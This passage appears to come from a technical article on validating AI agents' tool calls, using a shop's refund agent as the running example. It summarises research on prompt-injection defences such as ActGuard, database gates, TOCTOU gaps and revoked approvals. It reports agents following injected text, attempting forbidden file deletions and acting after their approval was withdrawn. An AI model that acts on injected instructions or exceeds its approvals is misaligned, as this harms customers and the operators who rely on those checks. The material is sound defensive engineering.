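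These frameworks respond differently when the validator crashes. By default, an error in a Strands handler ends the agent's run, but the developer can have it count as `Deny` or `Proceed` instead. In the Claude Agent SDK, a crashed `PreToolUse` hook lets the call continue to the normal permission rules unless the developer sets `onFailure` to `"block"`. Anthropic warns that a hook that catches its own error and returns `{}` doesn't count as failing, so the call continues even with that setting. A hook that times out, by default after 600 seconds, blocks the call. For refunds, the shop should choose a setting that stops the call when the validator crashes, and test it by crashing the validator on purpose.

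The validator must also check the final version of the call, because other code may change the arguments. Strands runs handlers in the order the developer registers them, and each handler receives the changes made by earlier ones, so the validator should come after any handler that uses `Transform`. In LangChain, the first wrapper defined is the outermost, so the validator should be defined last. Hooks in the Claude Agent SDK run in parallel, so a hook may not receive another's changes. A developer who needs to both rewrite and check a call there should do so in a single hook.

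Sample code should be checked before it is copied. Microsoft's sample check on record updates keeps the number of the last record fetched in a global variable. Two conversations in the same program would share that variable, so one customer's search could unlock a refund in another customer's session. The shop should store the number separately for each session. LangChain lets a wrapper run the tool several times, which is useful for retrying a failed search. Retrying a refund, however, could pay the customer twice if the first payment succeeded but the reply was lost.

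### Rules that read the database

Some rules depend on facts that are in neither the call nor the conversation. For example, an airline's right to cancel a booking can depend on the fare, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested short pieces of code called gates, which look up such facts before a call runs. A gate is a function

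$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The validator only reads the database and doesn't use a language model. The harness runs the gates in order, and the first one to reject a call stops it. The agent then receives the reason in place of the tool's result. If a gate crashes, the harness lets the call through.

The tests used the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, which FORGE's tests also included. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the written policy forbids it. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failed trials, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error, so an operator who read only the record of the run would not notice the failure.

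| Test | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o-mini, 250 trials | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Airline, GPT-4o-mini, 750 further trials | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Airline, GPT-4o-mini, success in all five trials of a task | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2, 250 trials | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Retail, 64 trials | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| BFCL, 200 entries | 52.5% | 51.0% |

The gain for GPT-4o-mini was almost the same in a repeat with new random seeds. The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be chance. The gain for GPT-5.2 is less certain, because its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody repeated the test. However, the gates rejected calls in 43 of its 250 trials, so the larger model also proposed forbidden changes.

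The last two rows are negative controls, in which Reddy and colleagues expected gates to add little. The retail tools already return an error when a call breaks their conditions, so the gates duplicated those checks. Success fell slightly, within the range of chance, largely because a bug in the gates blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. BFCL, a general benchmark of tool calls, has no hidden policy violations of this kind, and its gate never rejected anything. Similarly, if the shop's payment service already refuses refunds over 100 dollars, a second check in the harness mostly provides a clearer message, but the harness has to catch the mistake if the service issues any refund requested.

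The four gates also differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided that call:

| What the gate rejects | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| cancellations that the policy forbids | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| changes to a record that the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| baggage changes with the wrong price or allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
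| changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

They attribute nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate, but their evidence is mixed. When they removed that gate from a set of five, success fell by only 2 points, far less than the overall gain of 12.4. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points. This was true even of the passenger gate, whose rejections were all correct, so a gate can be right about every call it rejects and still not help the agent finish the task.

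Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the tasks they had been studying, so results on new tasks could be lower. They also didn't test whether repeating the same rules forcefully in the prompt would have produced part of the gain.

### Looking for the text behind a call

The shop's rules would approve an 80-dollar refund for the chair even if the idea came from a line an adversary hid in a gift note. To catch this, a validator has to examine why the model proposed the call. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether text from outside the user's request influenced the agent to propose it.

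Each time the agent proposes a call, it also names one to three tools that it expects to use next. At the following step, ActGuard compares the new call with this list. If the tool isn't on the list, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for passages related to the call. It doesn't refuse the call for being unexpected, because the agent may have learned something that changed its plan. The lists would also make a poor allowlist, because they included the next tool only 59% to 72% of the time when there was no attack.

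ActGuard masks each of these passages in turn and measures the effect on two tools, the proposed tool $f$ and the most likely expected tool $g$. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of a tool name's probability, divided by its number of tokens, the score of a passage $s$ is

$$\Delta(s) = \big[\ell(f) - \ell(f \text{ without } s)\big] - \big[\ell(g) - \ell(g \text{ without } s)\big]$$

Suppose the agent expected to send a receipt but proposed a refund, and each action's name is one token. With the gift note in the input, the refund has a probability of 0.6 and the receipt 0.2. Without the note, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. The score is $\ln(0.6/0.1) - \ln(0.2/0.6) \approx 2.9$, so the note made the refund much more likely relative to the receipt. ActGuard sends every passage with a positive score to a second model, the verifier. A small open model calculates the probabilities, so the method also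 works for agents that run on hosted models.

If the agent proposes an expected tool, ActGuard looks for passages that resemble the tool's arguments, because an attacker might change only an argument, such as the recipient of a payment. When Wang and colleagues removed this step, the share of successful attacks in one part of their benchmark rose from 3.0% to 24.5%.

ActGuard's verifier reads the user's request, the proposed call and the suspicious passages, and decides which passages contain injected instructions. ActGuard replaces those passages with a fixed marker, much as a blocked placeholder replaces a tool name, and the agent proposes a new call from the cleaned input. ActGuard also audits the new call and allows at most two such repairs per action.

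Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 ordinary tasks and 560 injection cases. In the table, each cell gives the rate without ActGuard and then the rate with it:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed during attacks | User tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% → 2.1% | 35.4% → 47.5% | 46.7% → 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% → 2.3% | 7.7% → 26.1% | 5.0% → 26.7% |
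| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.4% → 0% | 67.7% → 57.5% | 70.0% → 60.0% |

ActGuard stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most capable agent, resisted most attacks unaided. ActGuard prevented few attacks on that model and lowered its ordinary success by 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved even without any attack, so blocking attacks can't explain that gain. ActGuard gives the agent a new prompt that also tells it to keep using tools until the task is complete, which may account for some of the improvement.

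Attacks aimed at ActGuard itself didn't raise the attack success rate in either of two tests, but in one test the agent completed fewer of the user's tasks. The audit also takes time, and in one comparison the average task took 106 seconds with ActGuard and 54 without it.

### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule always reaches the same decision given the same call and the same data, and it takes almost no compute. Its decision doesn't depend on what anyone says in the conversation. In one airline task, the simulated customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 trials, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16.

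However, a rule can only catch problems that its author anticipated and that show up in the data. Suppose the customer writes that she would rather have a new chair than a refund. The shop's database doesn't include this preference, so a refund would still pass the rules. A model given the conversation could detect the mistake.

| Proposed call | Fixed rules | ActGuard | Model that reads the conversation |
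|---|---|---|---|
| 400-dollar refund that the customer requested | refuse it | passes it, because no outside text is to blame | refuses it if it applies the limit correctly |
| 80-dollar refund that a hidden line in a gift note prompted | pass it if the order and amount are valid | probably finds the line | may notice the line |
| 80-dollar refund for a customer who wants a new chair | pass it | passes it | may notice her wish |

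A model judge can also miss harmful content or flag harmless content, and how often it does so depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini as ActGuard's verifier, 87.5% of the passages it flagged contained injected instructions, compared with 69.0% with GPT-4o-mini. The agent also completed fewer user tasks during attacks with GPT-4o-mini (24.0%, compared with 47.5%), because the verifier removed information that the agent needed. DynaGuard also blocked legitimate calls when it misread the airline's manual.

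Rules and model checks work best in sequence. Rules can first settle whatever code can decide, and a model can then check the remaining calls. The model can block a call but not overturn a rule's refusal. In Strands, a `Deny` from one handler makes the framework skip all later ones, so this order also avoids running the model on calls that the rules have already refused.

### What happens after a refusal

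After a call is refused, the agent still has a customer to help. Agents in FORGE's tests usually completed the task after a denial. Recovery depends partly on whether the refusal message gives the model a next step. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from the reasons the gates returned, not just from the blocking. They didn't compare their messages with a plain refusal.

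A misleading reason can stall an agent. Earlier versions of Claude Code reported a hook timeout as a rejection by the user, so in sessions with no user present, the agent stopped and waited for input that never came. Current versions report the timeout to the model, and the agent continues. The Claude Agent SDK also separates the reason the model receives from the message the user sees, so the shop could give the agent instructions while showing the customer a friendlier message.

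A helpful rejection message can also lead the model to work around a limit. If the message mentions a 100-dollar limit, for example, the model may try several smaller refunds, which is another reason to check the session's total. The shop should write its messages in advance and not copy text from the rejected call into them, because the call's arguments may contain an injected instruction.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents recover when a validator offers corrections. Its benchmark has 580 scenarios in six areas, including customer service and email. The validator passes each proposed call, blocks it, or gives corrective feedback. After feedback, the agent can revise its plan and try again up to twice. If the problem remains, the validator blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

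Three checks examine each call. One looks for missing or invalid arguments, one for a necessary tool that the agent has skipped, and one for redundant or irrelevant calls. All three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are model judges in practice, although Naik and colleagues describe them as rule-based.

Without the validator, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. Adding the validator turned 30 of the failures into successes (19.9%) and wrongly blocked 2 of the scenarios that had passed (0.5%), so overall success rose from 74.0% to 78.8%. Across six models, the gain ranged from 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. The validator improved every model's score more than adding safety instructions to the system prompt did, and those instructions slightly lowered the score of GPT-5.2 Pro.

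Luck on a second run probably doesn't fully explain the 30 recovered failures, since it would also have turned more than 2 successes into failures. A greater concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and graded the results. A validator that uses the same standard for a correct run as the grader has an advantage it wouldn't have in a real shop.

The validator also left 121 failures uncorrected. In the framework where Naik and colleagues tested it, Claude Opus 4.5's most common error was omitting a necessary call, which accounted for 46% of its failures. The checks run only when the agent proposes a call, so they don't run if it answers without using any tool.

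An agent can also get stuck after a refusal. In one of the airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini kept proposing calls that a gate rejected, and it failed all five trials. A harness therefore needs a limit on repeated attempts, which the developer may have to supply. Strands, for example, sets no maximum number of retries when a handler uses `Guide` to send back a model's response, and its documentation advises handlers to count retries and switch to `Deny`. The shop should count refusals by tool and reason, because a model that changed the amount by a dollar each time would never reach a limit on identical calls.

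If an agent often tries to make a refund before searching for the order, the harness can prevent the resulting refusals by requiring `search_orders` as the agent's first call. Microsoft's framework has a setting for this, which lets the model choose freely again after that call.

Other refusals are wrong. The baggage gate rejected 42 calls, and in 40 of those cases the reference solution made the change that the gate had blocked. The gate is deterministic, so an agent that repeats such a call will get the same refusal. Reddy and colleagues chose the gates using GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks in which gates intervened. A team that changes its model should therefore test its validator again.

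To find wrong refusals, someone has to read a sample of refused calls and decide which were legitimate. That sample won't include forbidden calls that the validator let through, so the shop also needs to check a sample of approved refunds against its policy. When a faulty rule blocks a valid refund, the customer needs a way to reach a person who can approve it.

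## Why is approving a proposal different from validating its execution?

When the shop's validator approves an 80-dollar refund for the broken chair, no money has moved yet. The validator has checked the text of a call, using the session's history and whatever the agent has read about the order. The payment service acts on that call later, sometimes much later if a supervisor must approve it, and the order may have changed by then. Execution-time validation is the set of checks that a tool, service or operating system makes when the action runs, using the state at that moment.

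Written as functions, the two checks take different inputs:

$$\text{proposal check: } V(c, \tau, \sigma_p) \qquad\qquad \text{execution check: } E(r, k, \sigma_e)$$

In the proposal check, $c$ is the written call, $\tau$ is the task and the session's rules, and $\sigma_p$ is the state as the validator knows it at that time. In the execution check, $r$ is the resolved operation, the specific change the call produces once the service has looked up every name and number in it. The caller's credentials are $k$, and $\sigma_e$ is the state when the operation runs. The refund should go ahead only if both functions return "allow".

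A function's output depends only on its inputs. $V$ doesn't take $\sigma_e$ as an input, so it can allow a refund for a chair that another session refunded a second ago. The customer's request is in $\tau$, which $E$ doesn't take, so $E$ can allow a refund when she asked only for a receipt. Each check therefore allows some refunds that only the other can stop.

| | Proposal check | Execution check |
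|---|---|---|
| Where it usually runs | the harness | the payment service |
| Information it has | the written call, the customer's request, the session's history and rules | the resolved operation, the caller's credentials, the current record |
| Information it lacks | later changes, and refunds from elsewhere that the agent hasn't read about | the customer's request and the text that led to the call |
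| What it can do on failure | refuse, return advice to the model or ask a person, before anything has happened | refuse, or undo its own unfinished changes, but not recall money already sent |

### A refund that only the payment service can stop

Suppose the customer has one billing chat open on her phone and another on her laptop, and asks for her 80 dollars in both.

| Step | Phone session | Laptop session | Refunded on order 1050 |
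|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads that nothing has been refunded | | 0 |
| 2 | | reads that nothing has been refunded | 0 |
| 3 | validator approves 80 dollars | | 0 |
| 4 | | validator approves 80 dollars | 0 |
| 5 | service pays 80 dollars | | 80 |
| 6 | | service pays 80 dollars | 160 |

Both calls pass every rule in the validator because the order exists, the amount is no more than the chair cost, and neither session has made a refund before. Together, though, they make the shop refund 160 dollars for an 80-dollar chair.

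If both calls came from one session, the harness could add each refund to the session's total as soon as it approved it. That wouldn't help with two sessions, and even a total shared by all sessions would miss a refund that an employee makes from the back office. Every refund passes through the payment service, which can make the check and the change in a single database command:

```sql
UPDATE orders
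SET refunded_usd = refunded_usd + 80
WHERE order_id = '1050'
  AND refunded_usd + 80 <= price_usd;
```

The database locks the row, so a competing update has to wait. The phone's refund raises `refunded_usd` to 80. The laptop's refund would raise it to 160, more than the price, so the command changes nothing and the service rejects the payment. If the service read the balance, compared it in its own code and then wrote the new balance without a lock, it would have the same gap as the harness.

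The service also has to avoid recording a refund that it never sends. It can save the refund record and an instruction to pay in the same transaction, a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail. A separate program then carries out the stored instructions.

Retries need another safeguard. If the shop grants a 40-dollar partial refund for the chair and the service's reply gets lost, a second attempt would pass the balance check, because the 80-dollar total is still within the chair's price. To prevent this, the harness gives each intended refund a unique idempotency key and sends it with every attempt, and the service pays only once per key. The key wouldn't have stopped the refunds from the phone and the laptop, because each session would have created its own key.

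Signing an approval doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the shop gives its agent a signed permission to refund 100 dollars, and two copies of the harness are running. Each copy can verify the signature and spend the full 100. Schrock (2026) makes this point in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, an individual proposal to the Internet's main standards body, which hasn't adopted it as a standard. His protocol adds a shared record that reserves part of the budget before an action and reconciles it afterwards. It also distinguishes an action that never reached the outside world from one whose outcome is unknown. When the outcome is unknown, the shop's harness should look up the refund by its key rather than tell the model that the refund failed.

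### A refund that only the proposal check can stop

The harness connects to the payment service through a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program. This account may refund any order. Suppose the customer asks only for a receipt for the chair, but the model proposes an 80-dollar refund. The payment service finds a valid account, an existing order, an amount no higher than the price and no earlier refund. Its records contain no reason to refuse, so it issues the refund.

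Narrower credentials solve only part of the problem. If the harness passed on the customer's identity, the service could refuse refunds on other people's orders. But it could still issue a refund for this customer's own chair, which she may be entitled to but hasn't requested.

Stopping the refund requires a check that compares the call with her request. The validator in the previous section has no such rule, so it would let the call through. The shop could have customers choose "receipt" or "refund" from a menu before the chat starts, and let the validator accept `issue_refund` only if they chose "refund". A model that reads the conversation could also compare the call with the request.

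One program can make both checks if it has the inputs that each requires. For example, a payment service could also compare the refund with the customer's menu choice if it received that choice from a trusted source.

### A call can be valid and still be wrong

A tool's schema covers only a small part of either check. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) centers on the distinction between interface validity, which means that the arguments conform to the declared format, and execution validity, which means that a well-formed call can run. The paper uses "semantic misuse" for calls that fit the schema but don't help with the task.

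| Call in the shop | Fits the schema | Can run | Fits the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund of "eighty" dollars for order 1050 | no | no | unclear |
| refund of 80 dollars for order 9999, which doesn't exist | yes | no | no |
| refund of 80 dollars for order 1050, when the customer wants a receipt | yes | yes | no |

Sigdel and Baral tested whether a stricter interface reduces these errors. An agent had to diagnose software faults using tools that searched logs, read files, ran tests and applied patches. In one condition, the agent received prose descriptions of the tools, and in another it received JSON schemas. A third condition added detailed error messages that identified the faulty field. The prose and the schema for each tool came from the same master description, so the agent received the same information about the tools in every condition.

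The agent ran on a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. Eight tasks and three random seeds gave 276 scored runs, after excluding 12 that timed out.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the format | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that failed to run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Well-formed calls that didn't help | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
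| Tasks completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schemas reduced formatting errors by about a third, but unhelpful calls more than tripled. Some of this increase comes from how errors are counted, because only a well-formed call can count as semantic misuse. The three kinds of error add up to 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, so the schemas mainly changed the kind of error. The detailed error messages did not change these averages.

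The model is far too small to indicate how a current agent would perform, and because it completed no tasks, the test can't show whether schemas help an agent succeed. But the results illustrate why a builder shouldn't treat fewer rejected calls as evidence that the agent is choosing better.

### What three frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, asks a similar question about ready-made frameworks. Capability gating decides which tools an agent has. Per-call authorization decides whether a particular call, with its actual argument values, may run for this user in this session. A framework with only capability gating lets the model supply both the action and the reason to believe it's permitted. This is an example of the confused deputy problem in computer security, where someone with less authority than a program tricks it into misusing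 its authority.

Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of three public codebases to find out what happens after a model writes a call:

| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | the tool's name and, in common cases, the form of its input | whether the values are permitted |
| LlamaIndex | whether a tool with that name exists | whether the values are permitted |
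| Stripe Agent Toolkit | a fixed list of actions and the scope of the account's key | whether this amount, customer or payment is permitted |

None of the three had a default check that would refuse a well-formed call because of its values. Developers can add one, for example through LangChain's `wrap_tool_call`. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks when a payment arrives, so a forbidden payment could still fail even if the toolkit doesn't check its values.

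To fill this gap, Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, a program that applies five stages to each proposed call:

1. Scope: it refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list.
2. Authorization: it refuses a restricted argument, such as a destination account, unless its value is on an approved list.
3. Money ceiling: it accepts an amount only if it's a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. Idempotency: for tools that require a key against repeated execution, it refuses a call if the harness hasn't supplied one.
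5. Default deny: it allows only calls that pass everything before, and it treats an error in its own code as a refusal.

The shop's validator should work the way the money check does. It rejects amounts that are too small or too large, but NaN ("not a number") would pass because every comparison with it is false. Standard JSON has no NaN value, but some parsers accept it. Requiring the amount to be a finite number above 0 and at most 100 fixes the problem.

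ScopeGate's policy, including its first version, has to come from people or data that no model output has influenced. Otherwise, text that misleads the model could also change the rule that should block the model's action. MENTOR, which uses language models to translate a manual into rules, wouldn't meet this requirement.

In a demonstration with a simulated business, Mellafe Zuvic sent a fixed call that changed the account for payouts to one that nobody had approved. LangChain's default code made the change, and ScopeGate refused the same call. The other tests were small:

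| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 forbidden calls written in advance | refused all 48 |
| 40 rounds against a model that received the reasons for earlier refusals | refused all 29 forbidden calls |
| 10 legitimate calls | allowed all 10 |
| 10 trials with a payment agent using the model Latam-GPT | refused a forbidden payout in all 10 |

Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the program and the tests. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to rule out a substantial rate of wrong refusals. If ScopeGate wrongly refused a quarter of such calls, it would still handle ten without an error about 6% of the time.

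ScopeGate wouldn't stop either of the two refunds described earlier. The calls from the phone and the laptop would each have an idempotency key, and the published procedure checks only that a key is present. It doesn't have the current balance, so it can't check how much the shop has already refunded. If the customer wanted only a receipt, an 80-dollar refund for her order would still be within the limit, and ScopeGate checks the values in the call without having her request to compare them with.

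### Attempted calls and executed calls

An evaluation that counts only executed actions can hide large differences between models. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion test of prompt injection, 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. The test environment blocked any real effect, so these figures measure attempts, not how often a deployed system would fail.

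In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) counts attempted file deletions separately from executed ones. The test harness ran a deletion only with a token, a signed permission covering that action. When a forged record in the agent's memory asked for a deletion, GPT-4.1-mini attempted it in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. No deletion ran without a token, so the execution rate was zero for all four models.

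That zero depends entirely on the external check for the three models that tried to delete files. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have left the files alone without the check, at least in this test. Leong notes that the zero follows from the design, as it does for Uppala's proxy.

Leong then tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a real folder of files, comparing its contents before and after each run. The record containing the deletion request now had a valid signature, as it might if a trusted program had stored text from an untrusted source.

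| Permission held by the harness | Location of the target | Deletions attempted | Deletions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any | 123 | none |
| one folder | outside it | 83 | none |
| one folder | inside it | 41 | in 31 of 42 trials |

The last row shows an error similar to refunding a customer who wanted a receipt. The token covered the folder, so the deletion passed the check even though nobody wanted it. When the owner had approved a deletion, it ran in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the shortfall came from a limit on output length that cut off Claude Sonnet 5's calls. With a higher limit, legitimate deletions ran in 144 of 150 trials and unwanted ones in 36 of 42.

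The middle row shows why the execution check needs the resolved operation. In 34 of the 83 attempts, the path in the call appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led to a file outside it. A check on the text of the path would have approved all 34, but the check that followed the path to the actual file refused them. People who approve calls can face the same problem. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found in 2026 that some coding assistants wrote to a different file from the one the user had approved.

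In these deletion tests, "execution" means that a call passed the gate and reached the deletion code. Elsewhere in the paper, it means only that a model wrote a structured call, so those higher figures are comparable with attempts in other studies. Leong didn't test concurrent requests or changes made between the check and the deletion.

The shop should log attempted refunds as well as completed ones. Suppose it changes its model and forbidden proposals rise from 2 a day to 200, while forbidden refunds stay at zero. Customers have lost no money, but the shop now relies much more on its checks.

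### A gateway between the agent and the tool

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends checking every request from an agent in a gateway separate from the harness and the tool. The gateway applies rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies. It refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. Rules can use the caller's verified role and identity, the arguments of the call, and circumstances such as the time of day. The shop could permit `issue_refund` only when the verified role is "billing" and the amount is at most 100 dollars.

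The gateway checks a call before the tool runs, as a proposal check does. Like an execution check, it also verifies the caller and applies the rules outside the agent, regardless of how the model came to write the call.

| Function | Validator in the harness | Gateway | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies limits to the arguments | yes | yes | yes, if its developers include them |
| Works even if the harness skips its own checks | no | yes, if there is no other route to the tool | yes |
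| Verifies the caller's identity | relies on the session | yes | yes |
| Compares the call with the customer's request | yes, with a suitable rule | not from the inputs that AWS lists | no |
| Uses the current balance | only the copy that the agent read | not from the inputs that AWS lists | yes |
| Joins the check and the payment in one step | no | no | yes, with a transaction |

The gateway would forward both 80-dollar refunds because each has the same permitted role and amount. It would also forward the refund for the customer who wanted a receipt.

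The gateway can also limit the damage through the credentials it uses to call each tool. If the credentials for a receipt service don't work for the payment service, a faulty rule about receipts can't cause a payment. AWS advises passing the user's identity through to the tool, so the tool can apply that user's permissions instead of the agent's broader ones.

The rules can run in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them. This lets the shop find mistakes on real traffic, but in this mode a logged refusal doesn't stop a refund. AWS's rules engine can also generate rules from a description in ordinary language. If a model generates the rules, they wouldn't meet Mellafe Zuvic's requirement.

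AWS recommends pausing the workflow for a person's approval before refunds, emails and other actions that change something. This lets a person judge the action before the tool runs, but it also gives an order more time to change before it is refunded.

### The time between the check and the action

In computer security, this problem is called time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition, then acts as though it still holds after something has changed it. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers on execution security for these agents by their main mechanism and found only two that dealt mainly with TOCTOU.

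Many ordinary agent tasks rely on information that could change between when the agent reads it and when it acts. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo that required at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something, such as an email or a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. The study counted tasks in which a change could cause trouble, not failures that happened.

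They tried three remedies with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent planned. The third remedy combined a risky pair into a single tool, which removed the model's processing step between the two calls. In a test on messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

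With all three remedies, the gap fell by 95%, but the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell only from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks out of 66. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, meaning that nothing can happen between the parts, but the remaining gap of 0.07 seconds suggests that the tools are fast, not atomic. If the shop combined `search_orders` and `issue_refund` into one tool, the model could no longer delay the payment. The laptop's refund could still arrive between the search and the payment, unless the service ran both steps in one transaction.

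Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied agents that operate web pages. If $s_c$ is the page when the agent looks at it, $s_u$ is the page when the agent acts, and $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that action $a$ refers to on page $s$, the problem occurs when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

For example, agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost 600 dollars or less. The page showed 500 dollars when the agent read it and 700 by the time the agent clicked. The button was the same, but the purchase now exceeded the user's limit.

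All ten open-source agents in the study failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that identified buttons through the page's code often coped with a shifted layout, but agents that clicked at screen coordinates could hit the wrong button. Neither method protected against changed prices or expired login codes.

Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that records changes to the page while the model plans. Just before the agent acts, the monitor cancels the action and alerts the user if it has recorded any relevant change. This cuts the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but can't close it completely because the agent can't freeze the page while it checks and clicks. The monitor may also cancel harmless actions on pages that change constantly, since it doesn't determine whether a recorded change matters to the user's request.

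The shop controls its own database, so it can check the balance and record the refund in one transaction, which is a stronger safeguard than an agent has on someone else's website. Rereading the order just before the refund is still useful, because it catches most changes early and lets the model explain them to the customer. But only the transaction can guarantee that the balance is still right when the service records the refund.

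### Approvals that no longer apply

An approval can also become invalid without any change to the order. Suppose a supervisor approves the 400-dollar refund for the broken table and then withdraws her approval. A check on the balance would still pass, and the refund would still meet Jiang and colleagues' condition because it refers to the same order and amount.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found this kind of failure in published security notices for three agent products. Of 17 problems that the developers had since fixed, 12 involved an approval that never covered the action that ran. In the other 5, the approval stayed in force after something changed, such as an edit to an approved script. He also found that LangChain and OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, run approved calls without rechecking the approval or the outside state.

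He proposes that a service should make a change only if there is a complete justification for it at that moment. A justification $J$ consists of these parts:

- an approval that is still in force and names the exact action
- the facts on which the approval depends, such as the version of the order, all still current
- any earlier steps that had to finish
- proof that the request matches the action that the approval covers
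- permission to carry out the action by this route

If $x_d$ is the request and the state when the agent prepared the call, and $x_c$ is the request and the state when the service is about to act, a justification has expired when

$$\mathrm{Valid}(x_d, J) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\mathrm{Valid}(x_c, J)$$

The action can still go ahead if another complete justification covers it, but the service must not assemble one from parts of several. Suppose a supervisor approves the table refund when the order is at version 7. A price correction then creates version 8, and a second supervisor approves a refund at that version but later withdraws the approval. If the service checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches version 8, both checks pass, even though the only approval in force is for version 7.

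If approvals and orders are in separate systems, one transaction may not be able to cover both. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval system issues a short-lived reservation that works only once, for one exact action. The service uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change. If a supervisor withdraws her approval after the system has issued the reservation, the action may therefore still go through until the reservation expires.

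In tests with LangChain, this check refused 28 changes in 23 runs. Without the check, the same runs made the changes despite having no valid approval. The model had no turn between the loss of approval and the action, so even a perfectly careful model couldn't have prevented these changes. In OpenHands, agents using GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models fixed software and then tried to publish it after their approval had been withdrawn. A service that checked only the software's version accepted all 12 attempts, while the protected service accepted none. In 11 of 12 cases where the agent received no notice of the withdrawal, it then published to a test environment for which it had separate approval, as its instructions allowed. Choosing the justification added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds over a simpler authorization check.

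Telling the agent about a change also helped. In service tasks, a timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized changes by the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. The shop should therefore notify its agent when a supervisor withdraws an approval, so that the agent can tell the customer what has happened. The payment service should still check the approval itself.

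Requiring an approval for the exact action also gives the payment service some information about the task that it would otherwise lack. If the customer asked only for a receipt, nobody has approved a refund, and the service can refuse it. This works only if the approval comes from the customer's choice or from a supervisor. If the harness automatically approved every call that its validator passed, the payment service would repeat the validator's mistakes. The service would also miss any condition the shop left out of its policy, and it couldn't protect payments made through another route.

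## Does blocking a tool's name block what the tool can do?

The shop forbids `delete_customer` in every session. Suppose its developers tire of writing a new tool for each unusual question about orders and register `run_sql`, which sends any command to the shop's database in the database language SQL. They add it to the billing allowlist, and a billing agent can now write this:

```json
{"name": "run_sql",
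 "arguments": {"query": "DELETE FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 88"}}
```

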